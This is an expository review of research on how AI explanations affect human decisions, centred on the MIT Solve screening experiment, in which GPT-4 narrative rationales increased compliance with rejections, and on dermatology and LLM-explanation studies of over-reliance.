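# AI explanations as behavioural interventions: reasons for and against, stated uncertainty and invitations to disagree

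## How an explanation changes a decision, and how to measure discretion

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer, which a person can follow or ignore. A model estimates whether a borrower will default or whether a scan shows a tumour, and a loan officer or doctor makes the final decision. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than a hundred papers on AI-assisted decisions, on tasks from bail and diagnosis to student admissions. Institutions often prefer decision support to full automation in high-stakes work for reasons of safety, ethics and law, and they rely on the person to catch the system's mistakes.

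Many systems attach an accuracy record, a confidence figure or an explanation to their recommendations. The explanation might be highlighted words, a few similar past cases or, more recently, a paragraph written by a language model.

Suppose a reviewer screens applications for a grant programme and accepts or rejects each one, much as the reviewers in the MIT Solve experiment did. The reviewer is leaning towards accepting an application, but the AI system recommends rejection and gives two reasons: the budget omits staff costs, and the applicant has no local partner. This is a one-sided explanation, because it gives reasons only for the option the AI recommends. The reviewer is still formally free to accept the application. Discretion is the reviewer's actual ability to reach a judgement different from the recommendation and act on it, which is more than the formal right to do so. A good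 design preserves the reviewer's ability to reject bad advice without leading them to reject good advice as well.

### What the two sentences might be doing

An AI's reasons for recommending that a reviewer reject an application might report how the model works. If the reasons cite missing staff costs, and that omission lowered the application's score, researchers call the explanation faithful. The reasons might also supply evidence about the application, because a reviewer who had skimmed the budget now knows that it omits staff costs. Or they might simply persuade, because a confident paragraph makes "reject" look more solid even to a reviewer who has learned nothing about the model or the applicant.

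An explanation can easily have one of these effects without the others. A perfectly faithful list of forty weighted inputs can teach the reviewer nothing. A language model asked to justify a score afterwards can point to a real flaw that didn't affect the score. An explanation can also persuade without being faithful or providing evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that users mistake polished writing for reliability, since language models write just as fluently and confidently when they are wrong.

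One experiment separates persuasion from the other effects of an explanation. In 2019 Lai and Tan asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people working alone did barely better than chance. Participants had help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. Some saw only its label, others saw the label plus a heat map of the words that had influenced it, and a further group saw the label with words highlighted at random. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses the results. The real heat map raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the label alone, and the random one raised it by 7, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10.

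Random highlighting carries no information about the model or the review. The most likely explanation is that any highlighting made people more willing to accept the label, which helped because the label was usually right. Lai and Tan's figures fit this, since participants accepted the label more often with random highlights than without. The same effect would do harm on the 13% of reviews that the classifier got wrong.

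### The explanation as an intervention

If a meaningless explanation can improve decisions, then nobody can judge an explanation by inspecting it, or by asking users whether they understood it. The alternative is to treat it as a behavioural intervention and test it as one would test a drug. Assign reviewers at random, show half of them the recommendation alone and the other half the recommendation with the explanation, and compare what they decide. Guo and colleagues call the result the behavioural value of the explanation:

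value = average score with recommendation and explanation − average score with recommendation alone

The value can be negative.

They also prove that an explanation computed from the case file and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. Such a reasoner has the full file and the prediction and knows how both relate to the outcome, so the explanation only repackages what is already there. Any help it gives a real reviewer must therefore come from making up for human limits, such as skimming or weighing facts badly. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on the same work, Jessica Hullman distinguishes two ways an explanation can help. It can inform the reader directly about the outcome, for instance by giving the probability that the prediction is correct, or it can help the reader get more out of the file. Hullman finds it ironic that the field often leaves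 the direct kind, stated uncertainty, out of "explainable AI".

Behavioural science distinguishes nudges from boosts. A nudge changes the setting in which someone chooses without removing options or much altering the incentives, as automatic enrolment in a programme does. A boost builds the person's competence and leaves the choice to them, as a course on reading risk statistics does. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied this distinction to AI. Franklin places explanations of a single output nearer to nudges, because they give the person a small piece of relevant information at the moment of choice. Nearer to boosts are explanations of which inputs matter across all cases and counterfactual explanations, which show how the output would have changed had the inputs been different.

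For the grant reviewer, a highlighted line in today's budget is a nudge, while learning from many cases that the system marks down unusual budgets, including sound ones, is a boost. This distinction is Franklin's proposal, not a finding, and the same text could be a nudge for one person and a boost for another. To test the distinction, Franklin sketches a trial in which doctors look for pneumonia on X-rays with no AI, with AI alone, or with AI and one of two kinds of explanation, then return two weeks later to do the task unaided. If their improvement lasts without the AI, that suggests a boost. The fairest comparison at the second session is with the doctors who never had the AI, because anyone may improve by repeating a task.

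The difference between a nudge and a boost matters for discretion because a nudge towards the recommendation is just as strong when the recommendation is wrong. A boost can teach the reviewer something to weigh against the recommendation, but only if they notice the lesson and care to learn it.

### Two interfaces with the same score

Measuring any of this requires a right answer for each application, such as the verdict of an expert panel that studied it at length. Many decisions have no such answer. Where one exists, a false positive is an application that the reviewer accepts but should have rejected, and a false negative is one that the reviewer rejects but should have accepted. Both terms describe only the decision, whether or not an AI was involved.

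A second set of terms describes the decision in relation to the advice. Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A productive override is rejecting a wrong recommendation and reaching the right decision as a result. Over-reliance can lead to a false positive, when a reviewer follows a mistaken "accept", or a false negative, when a reviewer follows a mistaken "reject".

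All of these are actions, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one simply because it tends to agree with them. Their search returned 729 records, but only 22 papers met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether reliance was appropriate. They excluded several papers that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answers.

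An example with invented numbers shows what such records miss. The AI is right on 80 of 100 applications, and similar reviewers use one of two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (over-reliance, of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (productive overrides) | 6 | 14 |
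| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 90 | 74 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

Reviewers are equally accurate with interface A and interface B, getting two more cases right than the AI alone. Reviewers using B correct 14 of the AI's 20 errors, compared with 6 for reviewers using A, but they also reject eight more correct recommendations.

Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose every wrong recommendation was to accept a weak application, and every right recommendation that reviewers discarded was to accept a strong one. A then produces 14 false positives and 4 false negatives, and B produces 6 and 12. If funding a weak project does two units of damage and missing a strong one does one, A's errors do 32 units of damage and B's do 24.

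Agreement with the AI can't replace this breakdown, because reviewers who agree equally often can differ in accuracy. A reviewer who agrees on 90 of the 100 cases might have rejected ten wrong recommendations and made 90 correct decisions. Another who also agrees on 90 might have followed all 20 wrong recommendations, rejected ten right ones and made only 70 correct decisions. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, since a reviewer who often disagrees may be catching errors or overruling the AI at random.

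A better summary comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, to people who take AI advice. The hit rate H is the share of right recommendations that people follow, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong ones that they follow. Sensitivity, written d′, is

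d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For interface A, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For B, d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.30) = 1.04 + 0.52, or about 1.6.

Suppose each recommendation seems more or less sound to the reviewer, and right ones seem sounder on average than wrong ones, with considerable overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for right and wrong recommendations, measured in units of the spread. A reviewer with zero sensitivity cannot tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is a separate measure of how ready the reviewer is to accept advice, whatever its quality, and A's reviewers are far readier than B's.

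The separation shows that B does more than make people sceptical. If A's reviewers became strict enough to follow only 6 wrong recommendations, as B's do, but got no better at telling the cases apart, their sensitivity would stay at 1.1. They would then follow only about 58 of the right recommendations, compared with 68 for B's reviewers.

A person can have a high d′ without using the AI at all. A reviewer who never looked at the recommendations, and was right three times in four, would match 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.3, higher than A's. To measure the advice's effect, researchers need the person's own answer before they see the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the level of reliance only over cases where the AI's answer differs from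 the one the person would have given.

Berger and colleagues looked at those conflicts in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Under the formula, these pooled rates give a poor sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a strong lean towards one's first answer. The invented figures above are not comparable, since they include all the cases where reviewer and AI agreed from the start. These data do not fit well with the popular picture of people as credulous followers of machines. Berger and colleagues also found no general rise in sensitivity across 16 conditions that included explanations.

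### How good could the decisions have been?

A score of 82 correct decisions out of 100 usually shouldn't be judged against a perfect 100, because the file may not contain enough information to settle every case. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella when rain is forecast. That person has decided well even if the day stays dry. Experimenters should therefore compare each choice with the best one available given what the participant knew. To do this, they must tell participants what the options are, how choices will be scored, and enough about the odds to work out a best answer in principle.

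The three researchers examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 studies to which this standard applied drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to justify such a conclusion. Even those 10 rarely compared the results with the best attainable performance. Researchers whose experiment falls short of the standard can still conclude from a randomised comparison that an explanation raised accuracy, but they cannot justify the further claim that participants were biased or relied on the AI irrationally.

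Guo and colleagues compare people's AI-assisted decisions with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The ceiling is an ideal chooser who sees the file and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. The gap between the two is the most that collaboration could add. Guo and colleagues split people's shortfall from the ceiling into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

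They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed because people followed the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have fixed almost nothing. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, the best achievable performance was barely above the AI's own, so hardly any interface could have made the pair much better than the AI alone.

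The benchmarks are estimates. When every case is a unique text, a naive calculation can make the ideal chooser look almost infallible, so the researchers checked their results with a coarser version that groups similar cases. Still, a benchmark helps readers avoid making too much of a null result. In two other tasks from Bansal and colleagues, judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The later reanalysis found that those explanations added almost no information about the answer beyond what people's own judgements already captured.

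*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the field's best-known summary, pools 370 results from 106 experiments of all these kinds, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might shift their attention elsewhere.

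That result is now mostly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding also doesn't measure discretion, because if explanations only made people more willing to follow the AI, as the random highlighting did, people would still do better than they did alone when the AI was usually right.

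## A written reason with every verdict: the MIT Solve experiment

If explanations work mainly by making people more willing to follow the AI, people who receive recommendations with written reasons should follow them more often than similar people who receive the same recommendations without reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports such a comparison, made in spring 2024 with real applications to MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose. Each winner receives $10,000 and a route to further funding.

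More than 2,200 ventures applied to MIT Solve in 2024. Its staff reject about half of all applications before outside judges see any. Normally two screeners read each application separately and confer only if they disagree. The staff no longer had enough time for the number of applications, so the organisers wanted to know whether an AI could share the work.

### What the screeners saw

The researchers drew 48 applications at random from the 531 that competed in that year's Global Health Equity Challenge. Screeners at MIT Solve check five criteria in order and reject an application that fails any of them:

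1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The venture has at least a prototype.
3. It addresses the question that the challenge poses.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

The screeners told the researchers that they regard the second, third and fourth criteria as objective, and the first and last as matters of opinion or gut instinct.

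GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading language models, assessed each application against one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the researchers gave it an application from the 2023 competition that had passed and one that had failed. The model wrote out its reasoning and then estimated, as a percentage, how likely the new application was to meet the criterion. The researchers treated any estimate below 75% as a recommendation to reject.

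The researchers made this AI strict because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. They set the 75% cut-off with that aim and told the model to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion. It recommended accepting 20 of the 48 applications. Requiring an application to pass all five checks also makes the screening stricter. If each check wrongly failed a sound application one time in ten, and the errors were independent, about 41% of sound applications would fail at least one check.

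Screeners in the experiment saw either no recommendation, the AI's recommendation on each criterion, or that recommendation with a fluent narrative explanation of around 200 words. The model wrote the explanation before the score in a single run of text, so the explanation could influence the score. Lane and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a plausible justification, not as a faithful account of how the model worked.

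All screeners could read the full application and open a tab with an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without recommendations involved some AI. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. Five rationales of 200 words each would take an ordinary reader about four minutes, so few screeners can have read all five, let alone the application.

The researchers counted 72 of the 228 screeners as experts because they had ties to MIT Solve, 20 as staff and 52 as reviewers or affiliates. Even by this loose definition, about two-thirds of the screeners were not experts. Of these, 113 were undergraduates on a business data course at the University of Washington, and 43 came from the Aspire Leaders Program, which serves low-income students and recent graduates who are the first in their families to attend university. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*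 (Wright, 2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from a technology firm, both wrongly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators.

Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 applications in each. That produced 3,002 decisions, with roughly 21 screeners judging each application in each condition.

### Where the explanations changed decisions

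Without seeing recommendations, screeners accepted 68% of applications, while the AI recommended accepting 42%. Their decisions matched the AI's in 54% of cases, only a little better than the 46% or so expected if they had accepted 68% of applications at random.

Agreement rose to 73% when screeners saw the recommendation alone and to 75% when they also saw the explanation. Acceptance fell to 62% and 57%, respectively. The explanations barely changed overall agreement, but they had a large effect on the 17 of 48 applications that the AI recommended rejecting on subjective criteria.

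| Share of decisions to accept, when the AI recommended: | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting (20 applications) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Rejecting on objective criteria (11) | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Rejecting on subjective criteria (17) | 76% | 56% | 45% |

For those 17 applications, the recommendation alone made screeners 20 percentage points more likely to reject, and the recommendation with its explanation made them 32 points more likely. A gap this large between the two AI conditions would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). In the other two rows, the explanation had no detectable effect, and the difference between 18% and 21% is well within the noise.

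Lane and colleagues estimated the effect from 1,018 decisions about only 17 applications, all from one competition, so it could be larger or smaller for other proposals. When they compared decisions about the same application, the effects were 19 and 31 points, so the result is not due to which applications were in each condition.

Both kinds of rejection swayed experts about as much as newcomers. The one clear difference came when the AI recommended acceptance with an explanation: newcomers became about 16 points more likely to accept, and experts only about 3. In Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, an interview about the study, Boussioux said that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, but that this usually led them to agree. Boussioux added that the AI had been brought in to speed up the work but hadn't done so.

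### Reading in place of checking

The researchers think narratives end up "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", a phrase Wright quotes from the 2026 version of the working paper. A screener who sees only a recommendation to reject on quality has to open the application to find out what might be wrong with it, but one who also gets a fluent explanation already has an answer and may not look. The researchers connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something much better than they do. An account of why an application is weak can make a screener feel they understand its flaws even if the account is wrong.

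The timer probably made matters worse. Screeners took about as long with explanations as without them, so any time they spent reading the AI's reasons left less time for the application.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence from a later analysis of the same decisions. Screeners followed the AI more when its narratives were more persuasive and when its assessments across the five criteria were consistent. The researchers infer that people take a coherent story as a sign of a correct one. They may be right, but persuasiveness was not randomly assigned. It is easy to write a persuasive and consistent rejection of an application with an obvious flaw, and screeners might have rejected that application anyway.

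Rejections gained the most partly because there was more room for change. Screeners working without recommendations already accepted 78% of the applications that the AI accepted, but they rejected only 38% of those it rejected. Because the AI was stricter than the screeners, its advice would mostly move them toward rejection.

That explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the written reasons mattered for subjective rejections but not for objective ones. Objective criteria are easier for a screener to check. The application form asks for the venture's stage of development and for details of the prototype, but nothing on it settles whether a proposal deserves an outside reviewer's time, so on that question the screener has less evidence to weigh against the AI's paragraph.

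MIT Solve's screeners also said in interviews that they often give an application the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear objective reason to reject it. A few well-phrased objections could easily take that benefit away, whether or not they are sound.

Okoone reports that the researchers also point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. Rejection is easy to justify under uncertainty, since it commits no money and leaves things as they are. A language model can write a case against almost any proposal, which gives a hesitant screener a ready-made justification for rejecting it.

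We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these contributed. A follow-up could pair screeners with an AI more lenient than they are. If explanations still increased rejections more than acceptances, that would strengthen the case for negativity bias, because screeners would have had more room to move towards acceptance than towards rejection.

### Were the extra rejections mistakes?

A rise in rejections could be an improvement if the screeners had been too generous, as the organisers evidently thought. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarises the 2024 version of the paper, presents the additional agreement as a strength and calls the narrative approach "particularly effective". Its effectiveness depends on how often the AI was right, and the researchers' answer to that has changed between versions of the paper.

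In their April 2025 draft, Lane and colleagues tested whether screeners accepted the applications that MIT Solve's judges rated more highly. Each judge scored six applications. Without AI recommendations, accepted applications scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than rejected ones. The gap was 0.37 points when screeners saw only a recommendation and 0.31 when they also saw an explanation. For feasibility, the three gaps were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44, in the same order. Screeners therefore did better on both measures with AI than without it. The researchers wrote that the recommendation alone had done best, but the differences between the two AI conditions are small enough to be noise.

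Lane and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their conference paper later that year. People in both AI conditions outperformed those working without recommendations, and explanations did not improve quality further. They also suggested that explanations may make people more likely to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

The 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. The researchers use the decisions of four human experts as the benchmark and classify the screeners' decisions as correct, false positives or false negatives. By this standard, only screeners who saw the recommendation without an explanation did better than unaided screeners. According to Okoone, adding the explanation removed the improvement. Screeners with explanations accepted fewer applications that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected more that the experts wanted to advance.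 The researchers call the underlying pattern asymmetric compliance, meaning that explanations increase compliance with recommendations to reject more than with recommendations to accept.

Wright quotes the researchers' phrase "substantially increasing false negatives", but neither Wright nor Okoone says how large the increase was, so it is unclear how many good applications a programme like MIT Solve would lose.

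The April 2025 figures help show where such errors could come from. When the AI recommended rejecting an application on subjective criteria, screeners overrode it in about 56 of every 100 decisions if they saw only the recommendation, and in about 45 if they also saw the explanation. Judged by the 2026 benchmark, the missing overrides did harm only where the experts wanted the application to advance. The researchers claim that explanations suppressed these productive overrides.

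The change of benchmark may explain why the versions differ on whether explanations beat unaided screening. The judges' ratings show whether accepted applications were better on average than rejected ones. That average gap can stay wide even as screeners reject more good proposals. A count of false negatives includes every good proposal rejected, so it is more useful for a programme that worries about missing good ventures.

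The versions also differ on whether engaging closely with the AI's reasons helps people resist them. The researchers recorded mouse clicks for everyone except MIT Solve's own staff. In the April 2025 draft, Lane and colleagues concluded that, among screeners given explanations, those who clicked more were more likely to override the AI's objective rejections. They interpreted this as an emerging skill of questioning the AI's output and using it well, which they called "AI interaction expertise".

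Their regression suggests only that the AI had less influence on screeners who clicked a lot. Among screeners without recommendations, those who clicked about 2.7 times as much were 39 percentage points less likely to accept one of these applications. Among screeners with explanations, the same difference in clicking went with an 11-point drop, so heavier clickers in that group did not override the AI more often than lighter clickers did.

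Even that is only a correlation, since screeners chose how much to click, and a click might mean doubt, curiosity or trouble finding the right tab. The 2026 finding on productive overrides is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. Relying on engaged users to undo the effect of a persuasive explanation would be a mistake.

### An older model, a short timer and four experts

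GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, and newer models judge written work far better. *Times Higher Education*'s *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who compared Anthropic's Claude Opus with paid human experts at reviewing scholarly papers. Three former journal editors assessed ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time.

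A better model would make fewer wrong recommendations, so following it would do less harm. But it would also write more convincing arguments for its remaining wrong recommendations, and people might catch a smaller share of them. We can't tell from the MIT Solve results which effect would be larger.

Time pressure is a more serious limit on how widely the result applies. Few loan officers or doctors decide under a two-and-a-half-minute countdown, although many people who screen job or grant applications work nearly that fast. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave about 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that sometimes gave deliberately wrong answers. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports in *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady* that people who consulted the chatbot accepted more than 70% of its wrong answers, and that a short time limit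 made them check less and rely on it more. Reviewers with an hour for each application might use an explanation as a list of points to verify. The MIT Solve researchers suggest testing later stages of selection, where evaluators have fewer options, more information and more reason to check.

The benchmark rests on the opinions of four experts, who can be wrong about which ventures will succeed, especially when a proposal is unconventional. The benchmark also depends on how demanding the experts were. MIT Solve can advance only about half of its applicants. If the experts ignored that limit and judged every proposal on its merits, some of the "false negatives" would be decent applications that the programme would have had to reject anyway. This matters less for the comparison between the two AI conditions, because the same experts' decisions apply to both. Other researchers have studied one-sided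 explanations in medical diagnosis and data analysis, where the right answers are more certain.

### Three designs left to test

APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* quotes the researchers' call for designs that "preserve rather than supplant independent human judgment". They do not conclude that AI systems should never give reasons, and they think the right design depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Okoone reports that explanations that make people more willing to reject may be useful in quality control, compliance checks and fraud detection. A bank that wrongly holds a payment for inspection loses some staff time and annoys a customer, but it may never recover the money if it lets a fraud through.

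One weakness of this argument is that an organisation can get more rejections without a persuasive text, by making the AI's cut-off stricter. If the text also makes reviewers worse at spotting the AI's mistakes, the bank becomes more cautious, but its reviewers are less likely to notice when the AI wrongly flags an innocent customer. Whether explanations have this effect in fraud work is an open question, since the experiment covered only early-stage proposals.

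For settings in which people need to be able to disagree, the researchers propose three designs. They tested none of them.

The first is a two-sided explanation, which gives reasons both for accepting the application and for rejecting it. Lane and colleagues had already suggested in the April 2025 draft that the AI could offer several perspectives on subjective criteria. A screener inclined to accept would then see some reasons to do so, and would have to go back to the application to decide which side's reasons were better. The risk is that a model can write something plausible on either side of any case, and two equally fluent paragraphs could make a hopeless application look borderline.

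The second design discloses uncertainty according to a fixed threshold. In the experiment, scores of 74% and 10% on a criterion both led to a recommendation to reject. With a disclosure threshold, screeners would know which rejections were marginal and could spend their time on those. But Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's percentages were not true probabilities and that their 75% cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. An organisation would have to check the calibration of such scores against past decisions before using them to disclose uncertainty.

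The third is an interface that invites the user to disagree. In their earlier draft, the researchers similarly proposed that evaluators use the AI as a "sounding board", questioning its assessments and asking for alternatives instead of receiving a finished judgement. Several MIT Solve staff suggested letting screeners form their own opinion before they see the AI's. An invitation would be easier to add than either, since it could be a single line of text beside the recommendation. But it might do very little, because a screener who finds the AI's paragraph convincing has no disagreement to express.

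## One-sided reasons in diagnosis and data analysis

The MIT Solve researchers could check rejections only against the opinions of four experts. Photographs of moles allow a firmer test, because researchers know whether each one shows a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran such a test with 623 members of the public and a harder one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

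### Lay people and moles

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that an image-recognition model's predictions were right for ten and wrong for two. One group saw the prediction and the model's confidence, with no reasons. Other groups saw the prediction with a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

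Everyone answered twice, once with the AI's help and once without. Accuracy averaged 69.7% without help and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
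| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With only two possible answers, anyone who follows a right prediction is correct and anyone who follows a wrong one is mistaken. The table therefore shows how much more often people followed the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased this by about 5 points when the AI was right and 6.5 when it was wrong. These results don't suggest that the explanation helped people tell good predictions from bad ones. Its extra harm when the AI was wrong is also less certain than it appears in the table. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

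The written explanation still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the explanation would no longer give better results than the prediction alone once the AI was right on fewer than about 58% of photographs. That calculation treats every error alike, although missing a melanoma is more serious than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the improvement from AI help came from people correctly recognising harmless moles.

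Showing lay people similar photographs also increased over-reliance, though less than prose did. The increase was probably because every photograph had the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction, which made the explanation one-sided. Someone might see four melanomas beside an ambiguous mole, for example, but no harmless moles. The results therefore offer little support for the researchers' suggestion that designers might give lay people photographs instead of prose because pictures invite comparison.

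Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-rated written explanations produced results 12 points better than low-rated heat maps and 9 points better than low-rated sets of photographs. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

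Few of the written explanations invented a symptom outright. More often, GPT-4V cited a genuine warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case it mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma and gave as a reason that the two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and a lay reader who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find it. Checking the reason against the photograph, as a careful reader should, would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

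### Does more persuasive text have more effect?

If written explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should make people follow the AI more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants. Participants used a short table of facts to judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, made predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

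Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not detectably change, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the text became more persuasive.

When people follow a mostly correct AI more often, their accuracy may improve too little for an experiment to detect. Suppose explanations made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow every prediction, right or wrong. If the AI were right 70% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 3.5 points from following its right predictions and fall by 1.5 from following its wrong ones. The net gain of 2 points would be very hard to detect with 40 people in each condition. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but it doesn't prove that accuracy stayed exactly the same.

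Marusich and colleagues also found signs that the more persuasive texts made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They call this analysis exploratory, and the extreme texts contained exaggeration and manipulative language that few organisations would show a loan officer. Unlike most users, the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. If explanations increase over-reliance even with immediate feedback, they may well do so when errors take years to emerge.

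Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Quality Without Usefulness* whether an explanation's content matters at all. Their evidence is weaker here because the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The models made 2,730 judgements about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The explanations were good by the usual standards, since earlier ones of the same kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

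The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In the first, the models estimated how far off a forecast was. The models were right 42% of the time when they had the forecast, its inputs, figures showing how much each input had contributed and the forecaster's past error rates. They were right 39% of the time when they also had a prose explanation of those figures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

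The researchers report that explanations raised the models' stated confidence, and they conclude from a placebo comparison that the increase came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. The first task is only weak evidence for this, because confidence rose mainly when the figures appeared and hardly at all when the prose did. In another task the researchers corrupted the inputs, and the explanations seemed to make the models less likely to flag the resulting forecasts as unreliable. Random highlighting had a similar effect on the people judging hotel reviews, which makes the result more plausible. Still, an organisation should treat the result as a warning about using one language model to check another, and test its human readers separately.

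### Physicians, and where explanations helped

The primary care physicians had a much harder task than the lay participants. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points.

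HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 8-point gap could easily be chance, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out. The 95% interval runs from a 21-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4-point advantage.

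When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever aid they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical training protected the physicians. This may be right, but the task made harm hard to detect. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis relied on bad advice without lowering their score. Following the AI could lower the scores only of physicians who had started with the right diagnosis, and few had. If physicians were about as accurate on these cases as on the rest, their score could fall by at most 12 points, while lay participants started near 70% and could fall much further. The physicians who started with the right diagnosis mostly seem to have kept it, which is encouraging, but it does not show that physicians ignore bad explanations.

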